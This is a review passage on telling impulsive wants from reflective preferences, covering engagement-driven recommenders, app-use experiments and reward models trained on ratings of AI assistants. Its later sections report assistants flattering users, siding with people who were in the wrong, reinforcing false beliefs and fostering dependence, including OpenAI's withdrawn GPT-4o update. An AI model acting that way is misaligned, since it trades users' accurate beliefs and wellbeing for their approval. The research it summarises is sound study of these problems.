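In the first part of a session, Ana still wants to watch. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each video leaves her better off by v − W. Then she has had enough, and further videos are worth nothing to her, but she can't stop until one fails to catch her impulsive system. The expected number of extra videos is p + p² + p³ and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). Each of them costs her W. Adding the two parts gives

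expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility would be negative, she doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. On one app, q and p are both 1/2. Ana watches three videos per session on average, two she wants and one she doesn't, and her utility is 2 − 1 = 1. On another app, q is 2/3 and p is 0. Her average session is the same length, three videos, but she wants all of them, and her utility is 3.

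A full record of session lengths would show a difference between these two apps, since single-video sessions would make up a quarter of all sessions on the first and a third on the second. But in this model, swapping the values of p and q never changes the distribution of session lengths, so no record of how long she watched could distinguish an app with q = 2/3 and p = 0 from one with q = 0 and p = 2/3. If v were 4, the first of these would give her a utility of 9 and the second a utility of 1.

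### How longer sessions can leave her with nothing

Companies constantly test changes to their apps and often keep those that lengthen sessions. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 1/2, and each change only makes the videos more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Average length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0 (5 if she came) | 0 (−1 if she came) |

Ana's utility falls by 1 for every video added to her average session. The company sees her sessions grow until her utility reaches zero, and after the next change she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the longest sessions leave the user with a utility of zero. They suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

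The company in the model wants to make Ana as well off as possible, but it wrongly assumes that she watches for longer only when she is getting more out of it. That assumption would be correct if nothing were moreish and all videos had the same value.

Removing everything moreish could also be a mistake. Suppose funnier videos are both more moreish and more valuable, so that v is 2 + 2p. Ana's utility then rises from 2 when p is 0 to 3 when p is 1/2. Beyond that it falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.84 and she is watching more than seven videos at a time.

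A longer session can be worth less to the user even when temptation plays no part. If a company stretches a short repair tutorial into a long series, Ana may watch all of it because she needs to fix her tap. With q = 3/4 and v = 1.25, she watches four videos and gets a utility of 1. A shorter version with q = 1/2 and v = 2 would have taken two videos and given her a utility of 2.

### Asking, counting and interrupting

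Suppose the company asks Ana after each session how worthwhile it was, and she answers accurately. On the app where p and q are both 1/2, her answer averages 1 however long the session is, because half the additional videos in a longer session are ones she didn't want. On the app where she wants every video, her answer rises by 1 with each video. The company could also ask how long she had meant to watch. If she meant to watch two videos and watched three, the company can infer from the extra one that p is 1/2.

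The number of people who open the app is also informative. Users have different alternatives, so W varies between them. When p rises from 1/2 to 2/3 in the table's example, people whose alternative is worth between 1 and 1.33 stop opening it, while those who remain watch for longer. Longer sessions with fewer visitors are therefore a sign of moreishness.

Companies can also suggest a break, which gives the reflective system a chance to decide. If many users leave when the suggestion appears, many had probably had enough already. Autoplay has the opposite effect. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

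But someone might leave at a break because it annoyed her. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such conclusions depend on the designer's intuition about what an interruption does and "cannot be inferred from data alone". Armstrong and Mindermann would call that intuition a normative assumption.

### What she picks and how she rates it

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, are interested in which items people pick, rather than how long they stay. They give each item a value to the user, which they call enrichment, and a temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer's menu model also has two scores for each option, but Anwar and colleagues estimate theirs from choices and ratings instead of choices between menus:

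choice score = c × value + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = r × value + (1 − r) × temptation

The user picks the available option with the highest choice score. Her options include things she could do away from the platform. If she picks one of the platform's items, she rates it afterwards. The weights c and r lie between 0 and 1, and r is larger than c.

Suppose a reality show has a value of 2 and a temptation of 10 for Ana, and that c is 0.3 and r is 0.8. Her choice score is 0.6 + 7 = 7.6, and her rating score is 1.6 + 2 = 3.6. An analyst who knows the weights and both scores can work backwards:

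0.3 × value + 0.7 × temptation = 7.6

0.8 × value + 0.2 × temptation = 3.6

Multiplying the second equation by 3.5 and subtracting the first leaves 2.5 × value = 5, so the value is 2 and the temptation is 10.

An analyst who took the rating as a measure of value would estimate the reality show's value at 3.6 instead of 2. The error can also reverse the ranking of two items. A documentary with a value of 3 and a temptation of 3 gets a rating of 3, so ratings place it below the reality show, although Ana values it more.

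The inferred value and temptation depend on the weights. Anwar and colleagues assume that every user gives value more weight when rating than when choosing, because rating something takes more reflection. This is plausible, but it doesn't determine the weights. The same two scores would also fit weights of 0.2 when choosing and 0.7 when rating, with a value of 1.2 and a temptation of 9.2. Without the assumption, they would even fit weights of 0.7 when choosing and 0.2 when rating, with a value of 10 and a temptation of 2. In that case, Ana would pick the show because she values it, then rate it badly because it isn't tempting enough. Only the assumption about ratings rules this out, just as only an assumption about Ana's planner rules out the sign-flipped version of her.

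To estimate the weights, Anwar and colleagues need data on many users and items. They assume that a few characteristics determine how much each user values each item and how much it tempts her. They also assume that a platform can convert star ratings into rating scores and can learn the average value of people's other options, perhaps from a short survey.

The weights must also be far enough apart. If they are 0.3 and 0.8, a rating score that is 0.1 too high makes the estimated value 0.14 too high, but if they are 0.5 and 0.6, the same error makes it 0.5 too high.

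### Recommending something she will actually watch

Even a platform that knew the value of every film shouldn't always recommend the best one. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as their first DVD from Netflix. The researcher returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight when there was little else to do.

Anwar and colleagues therefore try to maximise the value of what people end up doing, on the platform or off it. Suppose Ana's c is 0.3 and she is about to open a gambling site with a value of 0 and a temptation of 8, which gives it a choice score of 5.6. A lecture with a value of 10 and a temptation of 2 scores 4.4, so she still gambles if the platform recommends the lecture. A popular science programme with a value of 5 and a temptation of 7 scores 6.4, so if the platform recommends that instead, she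 watches it and gains 5 in value.

Now suppose she would otherwise study for an exam, which has a value of 12, a temptation of 2 and a score of 5. If the platform recommended the popular science programme, she would watch it instead of studying and lose 7 in value. She would ignore the lecture and keep studying, so the platform should recommend either the lecture or nothing.

In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this strategy produced more value than recommending by ratings, clicks, value alone or temptation alone, even when the program had to estimate the scores from past behaviour. When the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less valuable, recommending by clicks, or even by temptation alone, did better than recommending by value alone, because it kept people away from those alternatives.

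Anwar and colleagues also ran a test with MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. The collection doesn't record which films people were shown or clicked on, so they simulated this. They took 25 ratings from each person in a sample, ordered them by date, and generated the recommendations each person might have seen. They treated films outside their sample as alternatives off the platform. After they fitted the model, their strategy gave users more value over 50 simulated rounds of viewing than recommending by ratings or by clicks.

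For this result, Anwar and colleagues set r to 1 for everyone, which treats the ratings as pure value, reasoning that people use MovieLens mainly to rate films. If temptation raises those ratings even slightly, the estimates are wrong in the same way as the 3.6 for Ana's reality show. The simulated viewers also chose exactly as the fitted model predicted, so the test shows that the strategy suits people who fit the model, but not that real viewers fit it.

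### Coming back

Many people never rate anything, so *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta, 2024) looks at when they return to the platform. It assumes that a worthwhile visit causes a lasting increase in someone's chance of returning, while the effect of an impulsive visit soon fades.

In their model, the rate at which Ana opens the app has a constant part plus a contribution from each earlier visit. After a time t, a visit contributes

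a₁ × b₁ × exp(−b₁t) + a₂ × b₂ × exp(−b₂t)

Here a₁ is the average number of further visits that the visit triggers directly through impulse, and a₂ is the number it triggers through value. The numbers b₁ and b₂ determine how fast the two effects fade, and Agarwal and colleagues assume that b₁ is larger. In most of their simulations b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1. If we measure time in days, 2 per cent of the impulsive effect and 37 per cent of the value effect remain after one day.

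Suppose an evening of celebrity gossip has an a₁ of 0.4 and an a₂ of 0.1, while an evening of cookery lessons has the reverse. Each triggers half a visit on average, so only the timing of the visits distinguishes the two. Immediately afterwards, the gossip adds 1.7 visits a day to Ana's rate and the lessons add 0.8. A day later, the gossip adds 0.07 and the lessons 0.15.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data of this kind determines both effects if the effects fade at different speeds, the sessions are varied enough, and what the app shows doesn't depend on when the person visited before. The last condition is hard to meet for a company that updates its recommendations after every visit.

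Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on data they generated from the model itself. When the effects of impulse and value faded at the same speed, the estimates of what appealed to each system were very poor. When they faded at speeds of 4 and 1, the method separated them well, and recommending by estimated value gave the simulated user the most value possible. Recommending by value and impulse together gave little more than half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly.

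The tests that compared fading speeds used over a million visits by one simulated user. At ten visits a day, Ana would need about 280 years to produce that much data. A company would probably have to pool data from people it believed to be alike, an option that Agarwal and colleagues suggest.

A more basic difficulty is that the proof identifies a fast effect and a slow one, but the method has to assume that the slow one reflects value. Ana has been going back to the cigarettes in her kitchen drawer for years, and if an analyst applied this method to her smoking, the lasting part of her craving would count as value. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addiction, and that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals. They still expect that, across many users, return visits are a better guide to value than clicks, because earlier studies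 found that people tend to stay with services they get more out of.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the platform's ranking algorithm would have shown them. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

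People choose whom to follow, so the most recent tweets from those accounts reflect at least one deliberate choice. The tweets the algorithm picked expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the most recent ones. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Reading them made people feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

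Participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. Yet in randomised experiments at Twitter, people had spent more time on the platform when the algorithm ranked their tweets. An analyst who measured preferences by time spent would therefore favour the algorithm, even though people's answers about political tweets give no reason to.

Temptation is a natural explanation, since an infuriating tweet can hold someone's attention without seeming worth reading. But people might also have given answers that made them look reasonable. Readers also reported that the algorithm's tweets made them feel happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted the increase in happiness but expected the other three emotions to decrease.

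Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets that each person said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but it may also have shown people more of the political views they already held. Someone could sincerely say she wants each tweet that flatters her own side and still not endorse a feed made up entirely of such tweets. Some researchers have instead built recommenders around people's stated ideals.

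### Why quick reactions dominate the data

Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that feeds would drift towards content that provokes impulsive reactions even if nobody intended it. Quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and more similar from person to person. A system trained to predict clicks therefore learns most about those reactions. The feed then provokes more of them, and they become the data for the next round of training.

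Lerman argues from existing evidence, including the audit by Milli and colleagues, rather than from a new experiment. Lerman recommends measuring behaviour, preferences and values separately, and using surveys and structured questions to find out what people want on reflection.

Those reflective preferences may also change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that people come to like things just by seeing them often. In one experiment, each additional exposure to a picture of a product raised people's rating of its proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In a simple model of this effect, each item a person sees moves their taste a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards that item. If the fraction is a tenth, ten sports clips would take someone indifferent to sport about 65 per cent of the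 way to being a fan. A company that then measured how much that person valued sport would partly be measuring the effect of its own recommendations. The models of the two systems, of ratings and of return visits all treat people's tastes as fixed.

### Paying people to use their phones less

In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song first reported this experiment in *Digital Addiction* (2021) and returned to it in a policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026).

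Some participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the other participants, a 39 per cent reduction. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less. Using the apps less for a while had made it easier to use them less later, as we would expect from a habit.

This makes it harder to treat return visits as a sign of value. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, if past use raises later use for weeks, the analyst attributes the increase to value, but it may just be habit. Allcott and colleagues point out that habits aren't necessarily bad, since people can learn to get more out of an app by using it. The payments alone don't show which kind of habit this was.

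Other participants got a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. They were not paid to use it, but 89 per cent used it, and over 12 weeks their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

The researchers had guided people through choosing limits to match the use they said would be ideal, and they think the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. Many people in the gym experiment signed contracts both to exercise more and to exercise less, which is another reason not to rely on the 89 per cent alone. But the effect of the limits stayed about the same throughout, and it should have worn off if people had set them only out of confusion or curiosity.

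Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimate that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps 31 per cent less, or 48 minutes a day less. This figure is larger than the direct effect of the limits, so it depends on the model as well as on what people did. It is also an average. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

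Participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps. But Kleinberg and colleagues' prediction that people quit when their utility would fall below zero assumes that users know roughly what a visit will be worth to them. Suppose Ana thinks that p is 1/2 when it is really 3/4. With the numbers in the table, she expects a utility of 1 and gets −1, so she keeps opening an app that leaves her worse off. She might eventually notice, but until then a count of visitors would not reveal the problem.

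Courts have begun to consider such questions. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish *addictive* features from merely *engaging* ones. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. It is merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time on the platform in future. Both kinds keep people on the platform longer, and Allcott and colleagues call for more research on how to tell them apart.

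Delays might help separate temptation from value. Some participants could override their limits immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others couldn't override them at all. If temptation fades within minutes, someone who still wants more time on Instagram after a short wait probably has a better reason for wanting it. The researchers are now using this part of the experiment to study how flexible such limits should be.

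### Which system is the real user?

In all this work, researchers treat one side of the person as the standard for judging the other. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective system's preferences as the user's "actual" preferences. They chose this standard themselves, since it could not have been derived from data about how people use an app.

In the model, each video also has a value for Ana's impulsive system, but this value matters only because it keeps her watching. One could keep the model's description of her behaviour and also count her amusement as a benefit to her. Suppose her amusement at the one extra video in her three-video session is worth 1.5. Staying for that video is then worth 0.5 more to her than what she would otherwise be doing. The whole session is worth 2.5 instead of 1, and the company was right to show her another video.

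There is a serious case for counting impulsive choices as evidence of what people value. The impulsive system differs from the reflective one in speed, and people can endorse a choice they made quickly. If a friend sends Ana a video of her dog and she immediately watches three more, she may not regret it. Slow deliberation can also distort choices. People order worthy films because they like to think of themselves as the sort of person who watches them. Huckleberry Finn's unreflective sympathy for Jim was a better guide than his deliberate judgement.

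The phone experiment gives this side some support too. About 42 per cent of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones. Participants paid to cut down reported slightly higher well-being overall, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. They weren't significantly happier or more satisfied with their lives, though a few weeks may be too short to tell. People can also get a great deal out of something they overuse. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American users, but cite estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to those users.

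The impulsive system, as Kleinberg and colleagues describe it, reacts only to the last video, regardless of whether it is nine in the evening or two in the morning, or whether Ana has an exam the next day. It seems right to count her amusement as part of the evening's value, but that doesn't mean the impulsive system should determine when she stops watching. And 40 per cent of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, so a company that treated every extra minute as welcome would be ignoring what many of its users say.

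Anwar and colleagues suggest that a platform could let people choose at the start between a recommender that maximises value and one that maximises engagement. They expect that people would always choose the first, because it serves the self that is choosing. That may be true of Ana when she sets up the app on a Sunday morning, but she might choose the other one if the company asked her at eleven at night, halfway through a run of funny clips. Her Sunday answer would carry more weight only if the company had already decided to side with her reflective system.

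## Comparisons and ratings given to AI assistants

A company that builds an AI assistant can ask people directly what they think of its answers. Someone using a chatbot may be shown two answers and pick one, or press thumbs-up under a single answer. Companies also pay people to compare answers. Picking between two answers takes more thought than letting the next video play, so these judgements might come closer to what people endorse.

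### From a judgement to a trained assistant

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual method of training an assistant. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, then adjust it using people's judgements. People can't judge every answer the model writes during training, so developers use the judgements they have to fit a second model, called a *reward model* or preference model, which gives any answer a score that predicts how people would judge it. The language model then writes many answers, and the developers adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely.

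To fit the scores, developers typically use the same softmax rule that gave a gap of 1.39 for Ana's smoking, with two answers as the options. Suppose Ana types that she has had a hard day and asks whether one cigarette would really matter. The assistant could tell her she has earned it, or remind her that she wanted to quit and suggest phoning a friend. If 60 people in 100 would pick the reassuring answer, the fitted gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Because reassurance always scores higher, an assistant trained hard enough on this score alone will reassure people nearly every time, and the 40 who preferred the reminder will hardly ever see it.

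Developers combine several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists scores for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (the company's description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. OpenAI decides how much each score counts.

Ana could pick the reassuring answer because she enjoys reading it, because she believes it, or because she would still be glad of it the next morning. The reward model receives the same label in each case. If she picks it only because she wrongly believes that one cigarette won't set her back, she has made a mistake, and better information would change her choice. Her choice resembles her smoking only if she knows that it will set her back, wants the reassurance anyway, and disapproves of wanting it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to correct her beliefs,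 see whether she still picks the same answer, and then ask what she thinks of her choice.

### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this kind of behaviour *sycophancy*, meaning that an assistant agrees with or praises people when it shouldn't.

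The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, a small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

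This episode shows that users approved of answers that OpenAI didn't consider good. People often cite it as proof that users want what they don't endorse, but OpenAI doesn't report whether the people who had liked the new version later wished they had got different answers. Some may have believed the flattery, and others may have enjoyed it without regret.

### Flattery that passes for honesty

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how flattery affects people who ask for advice. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time on average.

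The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got approval rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering assistant more and were more inclined to use it again.

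Each participant in these experiments saw only one of the two kinds of answer, so nobody compared them directly. The experiments also had no neutral assistant, so the ratings show only how much better people like support than criticism.

Participants often described the flattering assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They apparently thought they were getting an impartial opinion, and those who saw their adviser as more objective were swayed more by its flattery. This looks like a mistake. Someone who wants honest advice, and rates flattery highly because she takes it for honest advice, endorses her goal but is wrong about whether she achieved it.

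*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online comments about ChatGPT, describes users who lost their motivation and began to doubt their work after discovering that their confidence rested on flattery. Their attitude changed as we would expect if they had been mistaken. But other commenters valued the validation and said it had helped them, and some compared it to what a psychotherapist does.

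If the problem is missing information, developers could collect ratings after people have seen what the advice leads to. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences of an answer and showing them to the person before she rates it. This could help Ana if she underestimates how easily one cigarette leads to ten, but it would help less if she has been through it many times. In that case she can already predict the next morning quite well, and she may still want the reassurance at nine in the evening.

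### Choosing to feel understood

People can sometimes tell flattery from good advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled assistants: one that agreed with them, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the one that agreed. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

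Many people therefore chose agreement for companionship rather than advice, which makes error a weaker explanation here than in the quarrel experiments. They may still have approved of their choice, since wanting to feel understood is respectable, and most people who want that would stand behind it. In a separate study of 228 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants cared much more about getting emotional support from friends and family than from an AI. That hints at some discomfort with the majority's choice, but people can care less about support from an AI without disapproving of it.

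The choice may also have a downside that people don't foresee. In a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, those who talked to the agreeing assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social lives than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. Someone who learned this might stop wanting the agreeing assistant, or might still want it but wish she didn't. The second reaction would be a gap between what she wants and what she endorses. To detect it, the researchers would have had to tell participants about the downside and let them choose again.

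Another argument for a gap compares ratings with what people say they want. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people asked for truthfulness in AI more often than for anything else. They then had about 400 people each use one of four versions of the same assistant to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing the assistant for a wrong answer. The version instructed to be objective was right 81.9 per cent of the time, and the default version 59.6 per cent. Yet participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. *Position* (2026) makes a strong claim based on a similar contrast, that developers have made assistants more honest only by working against users' feedback.

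But the people who asked for truthfulness in the survey weren't the people who gave the ratings. The raters also had little chance to see the difference in accuracy, since they were discussing questions such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They may have found the objective version rude, and a person can want both the truth and politeness.

Some evidence also suggests that people's taste for flattery has a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Some could first discuss the decision with a chatbot, which the researchers made more flattering than usual in some conversations. People found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. They also seemed less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that was weaker. Naveed and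 Fain's results fit this, since neither of their deliberately flattering versions got significantly better ratings than the default.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the ordinary chatbot, which mostly offered arguments for what people were already inclined to do, still moved people with opposite inclinations closer together. They had surveyed experts beforehand, and 82 per cent predicted that the chatbot would drive these people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. If so, many people who give a flattering answer a thumbs-up know roughly what they are getting, and their ratings are harder to explain as mistakes.

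### Approving now and regretting later

Sharma and colleagues, two of them at Anthropic, used an automated tool that protected users' privacy to classify 1.5 million real-world conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave the user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. In one common pattern, a user asks what to write to a romantic partner, sends the assistant's draft word for word, and comes back for the next one. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

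The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that the user had acted, or made a value judgement, against their own values. These signs often included regret. Some users had sent a message the assistant wrote and then said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

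The high ratings from people with false beliefs again look like error, since most of these people went on believing and knew of nothing to regret. The regretful users come closer to disowning what they did, though someone may regret a message only because the other person blocked them after reading it. "It wasn't me" suggests more than that, because it implies that the words didn't express what the sender cared about. It is unclear how many people meant it that way, and the phrases come from summaries written by a language model, which convey roughly what users said but don't quote them exactly.

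Nobody in this study rated a conversation twice, so it does not show that people approved at first and changed their ratings later. A rating can reflect regret only if the user felt it before rating. Sharma and colleagues could see regret only when a user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone who pressed thumbs-up on a draft, sent it, and regretted it the next day without returning to the chat would count as a satisfied user.

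Some people in the conversations also sound a lot like Ana. One summary of users who relied heavily on Claude describes people who kept coming back compulsively "despite stated intentions to act independently". This is the study's clearest sign of a want that people don't endorse, and it comes from what they said about their own use rather than from their ratings. Sharma and colleagues don't say how many users the summary describes. They also allow that the high ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer, and plenty of people would endorse letting somebody else decide.

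Dependence is also hard to measure from the outside. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that standard questionnaires about dependence on AI didn't match participants' own view of whether they were dependent. Those who considered themselves dependent used chatbots more often, but their sessions weren't significantly longer, so looking for long sessions would miss them. People who consider themselves dependent also may not mind, just as many coffee drinkers don't mind depending on coffee.

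### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for a month. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions sound warm and eager for a relationship and others cool and formal.

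At the first session, people rated the warm versions as more engaging than the cool ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Participants reported increasing sadness when their conversations ended, especially with the warm versions, though most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. The researchers treat this sadness as a measure of *wanting* the AI, and ratings of how likeable and engaging it was as a measure of *liking* it. For 23.0 per cent of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Warmth made this somewhat more common, with one additional case for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cool one.

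This is good evidence that wanting something can differ from liking it, but endorsing it is different from both. A smoker may crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys, or she may enjoy every one and still wish she didn't smoke. A student may get little pleasure from a daily language lesson, miss it when the course ends, and fully endorse having taken it. Some of the 23 per cent may have felt about the AI as the smoker feels about cigarettes, and others as the student feels about the lessons. On average, the warm versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health, so anyone who endorsed the conversations because they expected such a benefit was probably mistaken.

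Kirk and colleagues' trial shows that developers who collect ratings after a single conversation will overestimate how much people go on liking a warm assistant. Developers could ask later instead. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" this way, as a person's support for a whole course of interaction when she looks back on it from the end. But the interaction may have changed her by then. In the trial, a month with a warm version left people more interested in having AI companions in future. If they also looked back on the month with approval, we couldn't tell whether they had learned that it was good for them or just become attached.

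### Instructing the raters

Developers could reply that these problems don't rule out ratings altogether. If thumbs-up ratings reflect passing enjoyment, companies can instead ask raters to pick the answer they would be glad of a week later, or give them written principles to apply. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) goes further and proposes a conversation with each person about what matters to them before using their preferences.

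Some evidence suggests that how people are asked affects how often they prefer agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers in three large collections of comparisons. In one, paid workers imagined that they had made the request themselves and picked the more helpful answer. They preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent, a difference of 10.6 points. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between models, the difference was 8.6 points. In Community Alignment, a project designed to study the values of people in five countries, it was 1.5 points.

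The contrast was sharper when users had said something mistaken about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the Arena voters may pick what they personally like and the Community Alignment raters may think more about values. But the two collections also had different raters and different answers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the instructions contributed.

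The GPT-4o episode also supports this reply, up to a point. The testers who sensed a problem knew the Model Spec well and were judging the model against it, and they noticed what ordinary users' ratings had missed. But although the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, OpenAI had no test for it, overruled the testers and released the update. In a test by Sharma and colleagues, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also did better than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers used this model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgement. Picking by its scores did not much change how common answers that did so were.

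Written principles can even bring flattery back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading rules, then trained a small model to score well on them. The small model wrongly agreed about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on rules that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes increased wrongful agreement and sometimes reduced it. Still, most people drafting principles for an assistant would include empathy.

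A harder problem is that the instructions may not capture what each user endorses. Suppose a company tells its raters never to favour an answer that encourages smoking. An assistant trained on their ratings will remind Ana that she wants to quit, and she will be glad of it in the morning. But it will say much the same to a contented smoker who asks which cigar goes with brandy. Ana gets an answer she endorses only because her wish to quit happens to match the company's rule.

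### Another meaning of "second-order preference"

Some machine-learning researchers use the phrase "second-order preference" for something unrelated to Frankfurt's second-order desires. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a footnote about ranking comparisons by the strength of the preference in each. If Ana prefers tea to coffee more strongly than she prefers jam to honey, the comparison between tea and coffee ranks higher. This ranking doesn't show whether she would like to have either preference.

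A comparison between two answers shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. Kaufmann and colleagues try to estimate how strong the preference is from response times, since people often decide faster when their preference is stronger. Some people are generally quicker than others, so the method compares times only within a group of similar judgements, such as those by one person. It ranks the judgements in each group from fastest to slowest and looks for scores for the answers that put a larger gap between the two answers when the choice was faster.

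Suppose Ana picks the reassuring answer over the reminder in one second, and a clear recipe over a muddled one in three. Call the two gaps in score r and c. The probability the model gives to this ranking is

exp(r) ÷ (exp(r) + exp(c) + 1) × exp(c) ÷ (exp(c) + 1)

The 1 in each sum represents a gap of zero and favours positive values for both gaps, which matches her choices. The probability is about 0.49 if r is 2 and c is 1, but about 0.22 if r is 1 and c is 2, so the method favours assigning the larger gap to reassurance. A method that used only her two choices would rate both assignments equally.

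In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method needed only 61 to 83 per cent as much data as the standard one to predict preferences equally well. In tests on real language data, Kaufmann and colleagues measured the strength of preferences by how much annotators agreed, so these experiments don't show how well the method works with real people's response times.

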